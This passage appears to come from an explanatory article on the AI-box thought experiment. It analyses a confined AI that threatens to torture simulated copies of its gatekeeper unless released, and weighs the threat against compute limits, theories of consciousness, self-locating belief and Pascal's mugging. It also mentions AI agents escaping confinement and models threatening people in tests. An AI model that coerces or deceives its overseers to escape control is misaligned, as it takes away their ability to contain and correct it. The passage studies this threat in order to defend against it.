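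Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, published the case in 2010. His AI first threatens to torture several million copies of the gatekeeper, each for what the copy will experience as a thousand years. It then says that every copy will begin in the situation the gatekeeper was in five minutes ago and live through the same conversation, and that it will torture only the copies who refuse to release it. Finally, it asks the gatekeeper how certain he is that he is outside the computer.

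The opening threat is against other people, so a gatekeeper who didn't care about copies of himself could ignore it, but the closing question gives even a selfish gatekeeper a reason to worry. The step in between makes each copy's fate depend on that copy's own answer. But a copy can't let the AI out, because it can only open a simulated door. The AI gains nothing when a copy agrees, so threatening copies helps it only if the real gatekeeper lets it out.

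As with a human prisoner, the gatekeeper has to judge both whether the AI could carry out the threat and whether it would.

### How much computing the torture would take

A thousand years is about 3 × 10¹⁰ seconds, so a million copies would live through about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds in total. If simulating one person for one second takes 10¹⁵ operations, carrying out the whole threat would take about 3 × 10³¹ operations. A computer that performs 10²⁰ operations a second would need about 10,000 years to finish. Running the copies faster wouldn't help, because each subjective second would still take the same number of operations.

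The figure of 10¹⁵ comes from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and sees less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ are needed. His examples of tasks include reviewing a scientific paper and solving mathematics competition problems. He deliberately leaves out whether such a program would be conscious, would matter morally or would be a continuation of any particular person. A threat to torture conscious copies depends on more than whether the AI can run programs that perform tasks well, because the copies would also have to be conscious.

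Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) estimates the computing power needed for something closer to what Armstrong's AI claims it will do. An emulation is a computer model that reproduces the inner workings of a brain as well as its behaviour. The computing power it needs depends on how detailed the model must be. A coarse model that tracks the average activity of groups of neurons needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is also Carlsmith's figure. But John Fiala, a participant in the workshop behind the estimates, thought that capturing an individual brain would take at least a model of how single neurons fire, which needs 10¹⁸. Adding the electrical activity within each neuron raises the figure to 10²², and adding the neuron's chemistry raises it to 10²⁵. The consensus in an informal poll at the workshop was that the necessary detail lay somewhere in the range of these last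 three levels. The estimates are also rough. Carlsmith points out that the 10¹⁸ doesn't seem to fit the method behind the others, and multiplying out the same assumptions gives 10¹⁹.

The table shows what each estimate would mean for a computer that performs 10²⁰ operations a second.

| What the computer has to reproduce | Operations per simulated second | Time to torture a million people for 1,000 years each | People it could simulate at normal speed |
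|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks, low estimate | 10¹³ | 100 years | 10 million |
| Performance on tasks, middle estimate | 10¹⁵ | 10,000 years | 100,000 |
| Performance on tasks, high estimate | 10¹⁷ | 1 million years | 1,000 |
| The firing of each neuron | 10¹⁸ | 10 million years | 100 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 100 billion years | one, at a hundredth of normal speed |
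| Electrical activity and chemistry | 10²⁵ | 100 trillion years | one, at a hundred-thousandth of normal speed |

In every row, the AI would need at least a century to torture a million people for a thousand years, so the gatekeeper can dismiss a threat of that size. But the AI might still do terrible harm on a smaller scale. As the last column shows, if 10¹⁵ operations are enough, it could torture 100,000 people for as long as the computer kept running.

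A computer that performs 10²⁰ operations a second is also very large. It would match the speed of about 250 machines like Fugaku, the Japanese supercomputer that Carlsmith lists at about $1 billion, though AI chips have become much faster since then. At a trillion operations per joule, roughly the efficiency of AI chips in the mid-2020s, it would draw 100 megawatts. An AI confined to a single cabinet that draws 100 kilowatts could perform only about 10¹⁷ operations a second. That is enough to simulate 100 people by the middle estimate of the computation needed to match human performance on tasks, or one person at a tenth of normal speed if the computer has to model the firing of each neuron. The gatekeeper can therefore use the electricity meter to estimate roughly how many people the AI could simulate.

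These limits aren't strict, because an AI might find methods that need less computation. Carlsmith compares his approach to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough but not how few would do. Still, to carry out the whole threat within an hour, the AI would have to cut the middle estimate by a factor of about 90 million. It would also need software that nobody knows how to write. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Carlsmith found in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, write that detailed emulations of the human brain may be decades away, if they ever come, although they think AI could speed up the research. A gatekeeper therefore has good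 reason to doubt that an AI with fairly ordinary abilities has solved this problem alone in its box, but much less reason to doubt it if the AI is far more intelligent.

All these checks assume that the AI has only the computer it is supposed to have. But in 2026, AI agents escaped environments their developers had tried to confine them to.

### Whether text is enough to copy a person

Even with unlimited computing power, the AI would need to know what to simulate. Someone who types 40 words a minute for an hour produces about 14 kilobytes of text. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model of one brain's firing neurons would take up 8,000 terabytes, more than 500 billion times as much. They expected that collecting this data would require a scanner that records details as small as 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Nobody has yet scanned a whole human brain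 that finely.

The comparison overstates the difficulty somewhat. Human brains have much in common, so an AI that had learned how brains work in general would only have to find out what is unusual about the gatekeeper's. It may also have seen his emails or hours of his recorded speech, so he should find out what it has had access to. But even a large archive would leave out most of what he remembers but has never mentioned. A huge number of different people would therefore fit everything the AI knew about him, and any guess it made among them would almost certainly be wrong.

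An AI might still make someone who is only roughly like the gatekeeper. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a model that reproduces the activity of one particular brain from a model that can fill a person's social role and, in the limiting case, fool people who knew him. The second might need much less data, since friends see only what a person does and says. The AI could also invent a person and supply a childhood, a job as a gatekeeper and a conversation with a boxed AI.

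The lack of data is therefore a strong objection to the claim that exact copies exist, but a weak one to the claim that somebody in the computer could suffer, because an invented person in pain would be as badly off as a copy. The lack of data also doesn't fully answer Armstrong's closing question. A gatekeeper's memory of his grandmother's kitchen doesn't prove that he is real, even if he has never described the kitchen to anyone, because an invented person could have an invented memory of a kitchen and be just as confident.

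### Why the AI would carry out the threat

Suppose the AI can torture simulated people and the gatekeeper refuses to release it. Torturing them after the refusal would use computing time and couldn't undo the refusal. By backward induction, an AI that wants only its freedom would drop the threat, as the union would drop its costly strike.

The AI may lose very little by carrying out the threat, though, and even a weak motive can outweigh a small loss. Suppose it would lose 1 in computing time by torturing someone and 100 by being switched off. If the gatekeeper will switch it off only when he finds that it has tortured someone, and he is sure to find out, the AI loses 101 by carrying out the threat. It would go ahead only if it would lose more than 101 by backing down. If he is going to switch it off anyway after such a threat, it loses the 100 whatever it does, and the torture adds only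 1 to its loss. A commitment that it would lose 2 by breaking would then be enough to make it go ahead, and so would a mild desire for revenge.

Switching the AI off therefore removes a reason for it to hold back, but also leaves it very little time to act. Suppose the computer can simulate 100,000 people at normal speed, and the gatekeeper can stop it within a minute of refusing. In that minute, the AI can torture at most 100,000 people for a minute each. Their combined suffering would total about 69 days, or 0.19 person-years (one person-year is one person's experience for one year). The AI threatened a billion person-years, about five billion times as much.

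If there are people inside the computer, deleting them by shutting it down might amount to killing them. The gatekeeper can avoid this by pausing the machine and saving the contents of its memory. A program restarted from the point where it stopped continues as if it had never stopped, so a pause would interrupt any torture without ending anyone's life. Pausing also gives the gatekeeper time to think without prolonging any torture. If the threat is true and the AI has already started, every minute the machine runs may put simulated people through another 69 days of pain.

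The AI could try to get round the switch by claiming that the torture has already happened. But neither releasing the AI nor refusing can prevent past torture, so p and q in the compliance rule are equal and (p − q)H is zero. The AI might add that it first ran a copy of the gatekeeper to see what he would do, and tortured people only if the copy refused. If its predictions are good, a gatekeeper who refuses can expect to learn that the torture took place, and one who complies can expect to learn that it didn't. He can't cause either result now, and decision theorists disagree about whether he should choose as though he could. But to predict him this well, the AI would have to know him far better than a typed conversation allows. An AI that foresaw his refusal would also have little reason to threaten him, so if he refuses, the threat is some evidence that the AI can't simulate him accurately.

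The AI could also try to get around the switch by threatening that, if it ever escapes by some other route, it will use the computers it then controls to torture copies of everyone who refused to help. The limits of the present computer wouldn't apply to that threat. But an AI that had already escaped would have even less to gain from carrying it out, unless it wanted other people to believe its later threats. The AI might also hope that other AIs with similar goals would take revenge on its behalf. The gatekeeper can reduce the danger of a later escape by keeping the AI switched off and making sure that no copy of it exists elsewhere. He can do little about revenge by other AIs, but he has no particular reason to believe that such allies exist.

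### What the AI could prove

A boxed AI can only use messages to convince the gatekeeper that the simulated people exist. It could send their diaries or pleas for help, but a program that can write fluent text could make these up.

A better demonstration would be for the AI to predict the gatekeeper's next reply in a sealed file that he opens after replying. A correct prediction would show that the AI has a good model of how he talks. But old friends can often finish each other's sentences, and nobody supposes that they carry conscious copies of each other. Suppose the gatekeeper thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the AI is running a conscious copy of him. If AIs that run such a copy would pass this test 90 percent of the time, and AIs that predict him without one would pass it 80 percent of the time, a pass should raise his estimate only to about 1.1 percent.

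The AI could also offer its own source code, but the gatekeeper might not understand it, or might miss a flaw that the AI had hidden in it. Even without such a flaw, the code would show only what the program does when run, and the gatekeeper couldn't tell from it whether that program is the one running now.

Measurements that the AI can't alter are more useful. The electricity meter and the amount of memory in use give an upper limit on what the computer could be doing. They don't show what it is doing, because a machine working hard on weather forecasts draws as much power as one simulating people. Engineers could pause the machine and search its memory, but they might still be unable to tell whether it was simulating people. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simple simulated microprocessor that they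 could observe completely. They found interesting structure in the data but no meaningful description of how the chip processed information. Recognising a person in the memory of a much larger computer could be even harder.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest a different kind of search for a future in which computers may contain many minds. A digital inspector with full access could examine a private computer, report whether a crime was taking place and erase its memory of everything else. The inspector's code would be public so anyone could check it. Bostrom and Shulman also expect that wider use of cryptography will make some things easier to hide. No such inspector exists yet, and a gatekeeper would have to be sure that the boxed AI hadn't tampered with it.

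Even if the AI could prove that it had bound itself to carry out the threat, the gatekeeper might do better not to read the proof. If the proof convinced him, complying might become his better choice, which is why the AI wants him to read it. If the AI expects him not to read it, it gains nothing by binding itself, so a gatekeeper known to ignore such proofs gives AIs less reason to produce them.

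A clever AI can reply that it has already bound itself to torture people if he refuses, whether or not he reads the proof, so not looking can only make things worse. If this were true, he would want to know, but the only evidence for it is in the proof he hasn't read. Without that evidence, he could just as reasonably suppose that the AI has bound itself to nothing. It isn't obvious that anyone has a general solution to this puzzle, which would also arise between two AIs that could read each other's code.

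In practice, the gatekeeper can examine the computer without reading the AI's proof that it is determined to carry out its threat. If he learns that the computer is large enough to simulate people, or where in its memory they might be, he can use this to protect them. Reading the proof wouldn't help him stop the AI, and would mainly benefit the AI.

### Whether simulated people count

H in the compliance rule is zero if the gatekeeper is certain that no program can suffer and that he isn't a program himself.

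Bostrom and Shulman argue for taking the suffering of simulated people seriously, though they describe their propositions as tentative. They hold that a mind depends on the structure of a system's processing, not on the material it is made of, so a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious. They add that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same abilities and conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of or how they came to exist. On this view, torturing an accurate emulation is as bad as torturing a human being. They call it "mind crime" when an AI creates conscious beings within its own mind and abuses them.

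The American philosopher John Searle rejected the first of these claims. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese. The man's answers look fluent, but he doesn't understand them, and Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding. He also pointed out that simulating a rainstorm on a computer doesn't make anyone wet. If he was right, a simulation of a person in agony only describes pain, and nobody feels it.

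In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block made a narrower objection. He imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. It would talk like an intelligent person but only look up its answers. Block's machine is a good reason to doubt that a program suffers when the only evidence is that it says so, but a much weaker reason to doubt that an emulation does, because an emulation reproduces the processes that lead a person to say such things. The argument matters most for the rows of the computing table that require less computation, where the program only has to perform as well as a brain and may do so by quite different means.

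A third reason for doubt comes from integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system's physical parts affect one another. Some of its supporters think an ordinary computer running a perfect simulation of a brain would have almost no conscious experience, because its circuits are connected so differently from neurons. Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory because it allows a system to have any amount of consciousness regardless of its psychological abilities. They think a good theory should help explain why people have the idea of consciousness and talk about it.

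Much of the disagreement is about this last point. An accurate emulation would complain of pain because of processes that match those in a human brain. If people complain of pain because they feel it, it is hard to see why the emulation would complain without feeling any. Searle would answer that the computer only represents those processes, as a weather model represents rain.

A gatekeeper who can't tell whether simulated people suffer can multiply the threatened harm, H, by the chance that they do. If he puts that chance at 20 percent, H falls to a fifth. This adjustment is small compared with the others, since limiting the AI to one minute of computing divides H by about five billion.

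The gatekeeper might also wonder whether a million copies matter a million times as much as one. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* raises this question with a thought experiment in which a visitor tells people that their whole world is one of 100 identical simulations. The simulations don't interact, and they follow the same rules from the same starting point, so they never differ. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. Someone who disagrees might say that the two runs produce only one experience. On that view, an AI that tortured a million copies in exactly the same way would have caused a thousand person-years of suffering, not a billion. This should give the gatekeeper little comfort, because the AI could easily make the copies' experiences differ slightly.

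A gatekeeper who worries about simulated people should also ask whether the AI itself can suffer. Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from brain scans of thousands of volunteers, with mental abilities that match or exceed a normal adult's. The company confines her, erases her memory, tricks her into thinking she has escaped and alters her mind until she behaves as it wants. They argue that much of this would be gravely wrong if done to a human, and that the wrong is plausibly just as real in her case. A boxed AI might have a similar complaint. That would be a reason to treat it better or not to have built it, but releasing an AI that threatens to torture people would be a very dangerous way to make up for mistreating it.

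### What kind of AI makes such a threat

An earlier calculation showed that a threat is almost no evidence of a captive's abilities if captives who can't carry it out are just as likely to make it. It can still be strong evidence of the captive's character, because an AI that makes this threat is willing either to torture innocent people for its freedom or to terrify someone with a lie.

Suppose the gatekeeper was 95 percent sure that his AI would be safe to release, and that one in 1,000 safe AIs and one in ten unsafe AIs would ever make such a threat. Of 100,000 such AIs, 95,000 are safe and 95 of those make the threat, while 5,000 are unsafe and 500 of those make it. Since 500 of the 595 threats come from unsafe AIs, the gatekeeper who hears the threat should raise his estimate of the chance that his AI is unsafe from 5 percent to 84 percent. If releasing an unsafe AI would do 1,000,000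 units of harm and releasing a safe one would do none, the threat raises D, the expected harm from release, nearly 17-fold, from 50,000 to about 840,000.

The numbers are invented, but the threat raises D whenever unsafe AIs are more likely than safe ones to make it. Language models have threatened people in tests that used fictional scenarios.

A good AI might also make the threat. If it knew how to prevent a disaster and nobody would listen, it might bluff about torture to get out in time. The calculation already allows for a few AIs like this among the 95. The gatekeeper can't tell them from the other 500 by their threats, and an unsafe AI could easily claim the same motive. A good AI would usually have better options, such as explaining the disaster to the gatekeeper and letting people act on the warning while it stayed in its box.

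### What release would change

The AI promises not to torture the copies if the gatekeeper lets it out. Once free, it would seem to have no reason to break this promise. But it might want to use the same threat against someone else, and might torture people to show that it was serious. It might also run detailed simulations of people to predict them, and not care whether they suffered. So q is probably small, but not zero.

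Release also changes how much harm the AI can do, so the gatekeeper can't use the same H on both sides, as the compliance rule did. If he refuses and stops the machine within a minute, the AI can cause at most 0.19 person-years of torture, even if it is certain to try. If he releases it, nobody may be able to stop it from causing the full billion person-years. If he thinks the chance that the freed AI would do this is higher than about one in five billion, refusing leads to less expected suffering for simulated people, even without counting the danger to everyone else.

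With the lowest estimate in the table, 10¹³ operations a second, the AI could cause 19 person-years of torture in its last minute. The break-even chance would still be only about one in 50 million. The comparison would change more if the switch didn't work or the AI already had computers elsewhere. Refusing would then prevent less, but once released, the AI would also have less reason to keep its promise, because it would have even less to fear from the gatekeeper.

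All of this assumes that the gatekeeper is outside the computer. If he is a simulated copy, opening a simulated door releases nothing, so complying does the world no harm, while refusing may bring him a thousand years of torture. The meter he reads would also be simulated, so the AI could make it show anything.

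## Whether huge numbers can make up for a doubtful threat

If the boxed AI is running a million copies of the gatekeeper, a million and one people are having the same conversation and only one of them is outside the computer. The AI can make being outside look as unlikely as it wants by naming a bigger number. A bigger number also matters to a gatekeeper who is sure he is outside, because even a very small chance of harm to enough people may seem too much to risk.

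### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

A **self-locating belief** is a belief about which person in the world one is, rather than about what the world is like. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga (2004) asked how confident one should be in such beliefs. In his story, Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable base on the moon and is about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force writes to tell him that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, who lives in a replica of the base and has exactly the same experiences, including reading this letter. The Force will torture Dup unless Dup surrenders within ten minutes. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

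Dr. Evil might decide that the fate of Dup, his duplicate, is no concern of his. But Dup remembers the same evil childhood and can reason the same way, and Dup would be wrong. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should think it equally likely that he is Dup or Dr. Evil, and that he should surrender.

The conclusion rests on a principle of indifference. If several people in the same possible world have experiences that feel exactly alike, each should give the same probability to being any one of them. If there were a million duplicates, Dr. Evil should give a probability of one in a million and one to being the original.

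Without the words "in the same possible world", everyone would have to give equal probability to living an ordinary life and to being a brain in a vat that is fed the same experiences, which Elga calls absurd. He thinks it is reasonable to give the vat very little credence, because it would make most of one's beliefs about the world false. That reason doesn't apply to a person who knows that he has a duplicate, since he could be the duplicate without being wrong about what the world contains. Elga retells a story by the philosopher Hartry Field in which a maintenance man is dusting brains in vats and has good reason to worry that he is one himself, because he notices that they are all running a program about a maintenance man dusting brains in vats.

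On Elga's view, the gatekeeper can treat the possibility that he is an invented person with false memories much as he treats the possibility that he is a brain in a vat, because both would make most of his beliefs about the past false. But a copy's memories record what really happened to somebody.

Elga argues for the principle with a coin toss. Al goes to sleep knowing that researchers will toss a coin with a 10 percent chance of heads and will duplicate him however it lands. When he wakes, he should still assign heads a probability of 10 percent. Learning that he is the original should not change this, because the toss made no difference to the duplication. Elga also claims that the probability should stay at 10 percent if Al learns that either the coin landed heads and he is the original, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

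Let a be the probability that Al is the original. The third claim then requires

0.1a ÷ (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)) = 0.1,

which is true only if a is one half. If Al trusted his memories enough to set a at 0.8, the left side would be 0.08 ÷ 0.26, or about 31 percent. So nearly everything depends on the third claim.

Elga defends it by supposing that the researchers let only one of the two wake up, the original after heads and the duplicate after tails. Al knew the night before that somebody with his memories would wake up either way, so he learns nothing about the coin by waking up. If he trusted his memories completely, he would wake up overjoyed that the coin had landed heads, which had only a 10 percent chance, and a duplicate who woke up would be just as overjoyed.

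Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, replied that this confuses two kinds of ignorance. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same chance. In an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes, someone who wonders what copper will cost in twenty years has no good reason to choose any particular probability. Weatherson thinks that ignorance about which person one is resembles the copper case, and he would describe it with a range of probabilities. Dr. Evil might give "I am Dr. Evil" and "I am Dup" a range of 20 to 80 percent each, which treats the two alike without setting either at 50 percent.

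Weatherson then turns to the sleeper who wakes alone. Suppose Mack bets on a six-horse race by rolling a fair die, and his neighbour Jane knows this but knows nothing about horses. She gives a probability of one in six to the die having shown a 2, but no particular probability to horse 2 having won. Then she hears a party next door and realises that Mack's horse won. She now knows that the die showed a 2 if and only if horse 2 won, and Weatherson thinks she no longer has a definite probability for the die either. Similarly, the sleeper who wakes alone learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, so the result of the toss may become as uncertain to him as his identity.

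Weatherson also shows that indifference causes a problem when nobody knows how many duplicates there will be. Dr. Evil tells Odysseus that he will roll a die and torture him if it shows a 6. Otherwise he will release Odysseus, make two duplicates of him as he was when he came in, tell them the same story and roll once for both. If that roll isn't a 6 either, he will make two duplicates of each of them, and so on. Odysseus can reason that the next roll has a one in six chance of leading to torture. But if there is only ever one Odysseus, Dr. Evil tortures him. If there are three, he tortures two, and if there are seven, he tortures four. Whatever the total, indifference makes the chance of torture more than half. So someone who accepts Elga's principle has to give up the natural idea that anything with a better than even chance in every possible case has a better than even chance overall.

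Weatherson doesn't claim to have refuted Elga outright, and his alternative offers Dr. Evil little comfort. A range of 20 to 80 percent still leaves a serious chance that he is Dup. He also may not be able to decide what to do based on that range, because surrender might be the better choice at one end but not at the other.

Elga was not entirely comfortable with his conclusion. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in his base, each in the same state of mind as he was, and arranging to torture any that surrendered. With one Dup and 300 such brains, his chance of being Dup would be 1 in 302, so he should refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains and Dr. Evil with millions, and Elga disliked the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a race.

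### When the copies may not exist

Dr. Evil knows that Dup exists, whereas the gatekeeper has only the AI's word that copies of him exist. Let r be the probability that there are copies in exactly the gatekeeper's state of mind, and N the number of them if there are any. Elga's principle covers how he should divide his belief about which person he is in a world with copies, but not how likely he should think such a world is.

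Philosophers usually argue about this using the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. After heads, they wake her once, on Monday. After tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the plan, and when she wakes she has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. **Halfers**, who included the philosopher David Lewis, answer one half, because she always knew that she would wake and has learned nothing about the coin. **Thirders**, who include Elga, answer one third, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

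A halfer gatekeeper reasons that somebody in his state of mind would be having this conversation whether or not the AI had made copies. The conversation therefore doesn't change r. He divides r equally among the N + 1 people who would exist if the AI were telling the truth, and N of them are copies, so his chance of being a copy is

rN/(N + 1).

His confidence that he is one of the copies can never exceed r, the probability he gives to the copies existing. If he thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that they exist, then no number the AI names can make him more than 0.1 percent confident that he is one of them.

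A thirder gives weight to each person he might be. The one gatekeeper in a world without copies gets a weight of 1 − r, and each of the N + 1 people in a world with copies gets a weight of r. The weights add up to rN + 1, and the copies have rN of that total, so his chance of being a copy is

rN/(rN + 1).

This approaches certainty as N grows. The two methods give very different answers if r is 0.001 and N is one million.

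| Who he might be | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| The original, and there are no copies | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| The original, and there are copies | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% |
| One of the copies | 0.1% | 99.9% |

A thirder can defend their answer by imagining 1,000 laboratories in which a boxed AI makes this threat, with the threat true in exactly one of them. Then 1,000 real gatekeepers and a million copies hear the threat, so 99.9 percent of those who hear it are copies. The halfer can reply that there is only one laboratory, and that the other 999 are just possibilities with no actual people in them.

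Both methods have awkward consequences. Suppose the halfer in the table learns that he is outside the computer. His probability that the copies exist then falls from one in 1,000 to about one in a billion, although he has learned only who he is, not what the computer is running. The same thing happens in Sleeping Beauty. The researchers can toss the coin on Monday night, since they wake her on Monday either way. If they tell a halfer that it is Monday, she has to believe that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet is twice as likely to land heads as tails.

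The AI can convince the thirder of almost anything, however. Hearing the threat raises his probability that the copies exist from 0.1 percent to 99.9 percent, merely because there would be so many of them. Nick Bostrom illustrated the same oddity with a philosopher who hears of two theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many people as the other. The philosopher tells the physicists that they don't need to run an experiment, because he is already almost certain that the theory with more people is true.

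But a thirder doesn't have to believe bigger claims more, because r can fall as N rises. A billion copies would strain the computer far more than a million, so he might give one chance in 1,000 to a million copies but only one in a trillion to a billion. Then rN falls from 1,000 to 0.001, and his chance of being a copy falls from 99.9 percent to 0.1 percent.

### What a possible copy should do

A gatekeeper who is 99.9 percent sure of being a copy still can't safely agree to open the door. A copy can release nobody, but exact copies that receive exactly the same messages give the same answer, so if he agrees, the original gatekeeper also agrees to open the real door.

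Suppose that releasing the AI would kill 1,000 people, and that if the copies exist, the AI will certainly torture those who refuse. Let T be the harm of torturing one copy, measured in lives. Consider first a gatekeeper who counts only what his own answer causes. If he is a thirder with the figures in the table, he is 1,000 times as likely to be a copy as to be the original, so he should comply if T is more than one life, as it surely is for a thousand years of torture. If he is a halfer, he is about 1,000 times as likely to be the original, so he should comply only if T is more than about a million lives.

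Suppose the halfer takes into account that everyone in his position will answer alike. There is one chance in 1,000 that the copies exist, and if they do, his refusal means a million refusals. The expected harm of refusing is 0.001 × 1,000,000 × T, or 1,000T, and the harm of complying is 1,000 lives. He should comply if T is a greater harm than the loss of one life, just as the thirder should. In general, both compare rNT with D.

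Someone who knew r and N and chose a rule before the conversation started would make the same comparison. So the dispute between halfers and thirders may not affect the gatekeeper's decision much, as long as he counts the copies only once. A thirder who also treated his refusal as a million refusals would be counting them twice, first in the chance that he is a copy and again in the harm, and he would comply even if T were worth only a thousandth of a life.

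All this applies to a gatekeeper who cares about his copies as he would about other people. A selfish gatekeeper knows before the conversation that he is the original, so he would willingly promise to refuse, whatever happens to any copies. Once the conversation has begun, he may be one of the copies. Whether he should still refuse depends on how strong the case is for refusal as a policy.

For anyone less selfish, the AI's question about who he is adds nothing to the threat against other people. In the compliance rule, NT is H, the total harm threatened, and r takes the place of p − q, the amount by which refusing raises the chance of that harm. The remaining question is whether a large enough H can make up for a p − q close to zero.

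### Pascal's mugging

Suppose the gatekeeper puts p − q at one in a billion and D at 1,000 lives, and counts each victim's torture as no worse than a death. By the compliance rule, he should give in once the AI threatens more than a trillion people. If it threatens a quadrillion, complying saves a million lives on average and loses 1,000. The AI can raise the number from a trillion to a quadrillion, or far higher, without effort.

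This problem is called **Pascal's mugging**, after Blaise Pascal, the French philosopher who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) named the problem and used only finite numbers. In the passage quoted on the *Pascal's mugging* page of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. With one arrow, 3^3 is 27. With two, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. The stranger's number has four arrows and is far larger still.

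Yudkowsky worried about how a reasoning machine would set its probabilities. The usual mathematical versions of Occam's razor give a hypothesis a lower probability if it takes a longer computer program to describe, regardless of how long the program would run. Suppose that each extra binary digit in the description halves the probability. A mugger who adds 100 digits to his story makes it about 10³⁰ times less likely, but with those digits he can describe a number so large that dividing it by 10³⁰ makes no noticeable difference.

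*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the threat into a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back twice its contents the next day. Pascal doesn't trust him, and trusts him less as the promised sums grow, since he doubts the man even has 20,000 livres. The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that this is true and that the man will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The ten livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days (10¹⁸). On average, Pascal would gain 100 happy days in exchange for one. He can find no mistake in the arithmetic, and he hands over the wallet.

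Few people think he should have done so, but they disagree about where he went wrong.

### Capping the harm or ignoring small chances

Bostrom's Pascal values 2,000 happy days twice as much as 1,000, however many he already has. A gatekeeper could instead limit how bad he considers any outcome. Suppose he counts the deaths of n people as B(1 − e^(−n/B)), where B is 100 billion. A million deaths then count as 999,995, so he judges ordinary disasters almost exactly as other people do. A trillion deaths count as slightly less than 100 billion, and no number of deaths counts as more than 100 billion. If p − q is one in a billion, the AI can't threaten him with an expected loss of more than 100 lives by his count, so he refuses to give up 1,000 lives to avoid it.

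Weatherson cites an independent argument for having some cap, a proof by the philosopher Vann McGee that a bookmaker can exploit almost anyone whose values have no upper limit. Such a person will accept a series of bets that each look good but together are certain to lose.

The cap causes a problem because this gatekeeper barely counts additional victims near it. If a disaster grows from one trillion victims to ten trillion, he counts the additional nine trillion as about 4.5 million. If it grows from ten trillion to 100 trillion, he counts the increase as far less than a single life, so he wouldn't let one person die to spare the other 90 trillion. The cap also has to be in the right place, because if he had set it at ten trillion, the AI could threaten him with an expected loss of almost 10,000 lives, and he would give in.

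He also has to decide which victims to count. If the cap applies to all the suffering in history, and 50 billion people have already suffered terribly, each new victim counts for only about 0.6 of a life. Whether he opens the door could then depend on how many people suffered in ancient Egypt. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) lists this among the costs of rejecting what Wilkinson calls fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a guaranteed modest one. *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2023) defends the Egyptian argument against two critics.

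A simpler remedy is to treat any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million, as zero. People do something like this every day when they cross the road. But a risk that is negligible for one person may not be when many people take it. If a million gatekeepers each ignore an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 percent.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, raise a related difficulty. A mugger might be quite likely to knock Pascal out in the next few seconds, but the chance that he will do so in any particular quadrillionth of a second is tiny. If Pascal ignored each of those chances separately, he would ignore the whole danger. He has to group the possibilities before applying his threshold, and he needs a reason for grouping them one way rather than another.

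A threshold also makes tiny differences in probability matter far too much. Someone who ignores every chance below one in a million would give weight to a chance just above the cut-off that one person will die, but none to a chance just below it that everyone will die. Wilkinson argues that the problem extends beyond simple thresholds, and that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either accept an absurd sensitivity of this kind or judge pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently.

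Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas reached a similar result in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Their argument proceeds in small steps and applies to harms as well as benefits. A 99.9 percent chance that 10,000 people will die seems worse than the certain deaths of 1,000. Multiplying the deaths by ten again and reducing the probability by a thousandth of its current value seems to make the prospect worse again. After about 20,700 such steps, the probability has fallen to one in a billion and the number of deaths has more than 20,000 digits. If each step makes things worse, the last prospect is worse than the first, and the gatekeeper should let 1,000 people die to avoid it.

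The gatekeeper can resist in two ways. He can stop at some step and hold that no increase in the number of victims would outweigh a slightly smaller chance of harm. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and both the cap and the threshold lead to it. Or he can deny that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A must be worse than C. If he does neither, he is what they call reckless, and will give up something certain for a tiny chance of affecting something enormous. Wilkinson thinks recklessness is more plausible than the alternatives. He may be right, but to justify opening the door, the gatekeeper would also need some reason to think that doing so makes the enormous harm less likely.

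### Doubting bigger claims more

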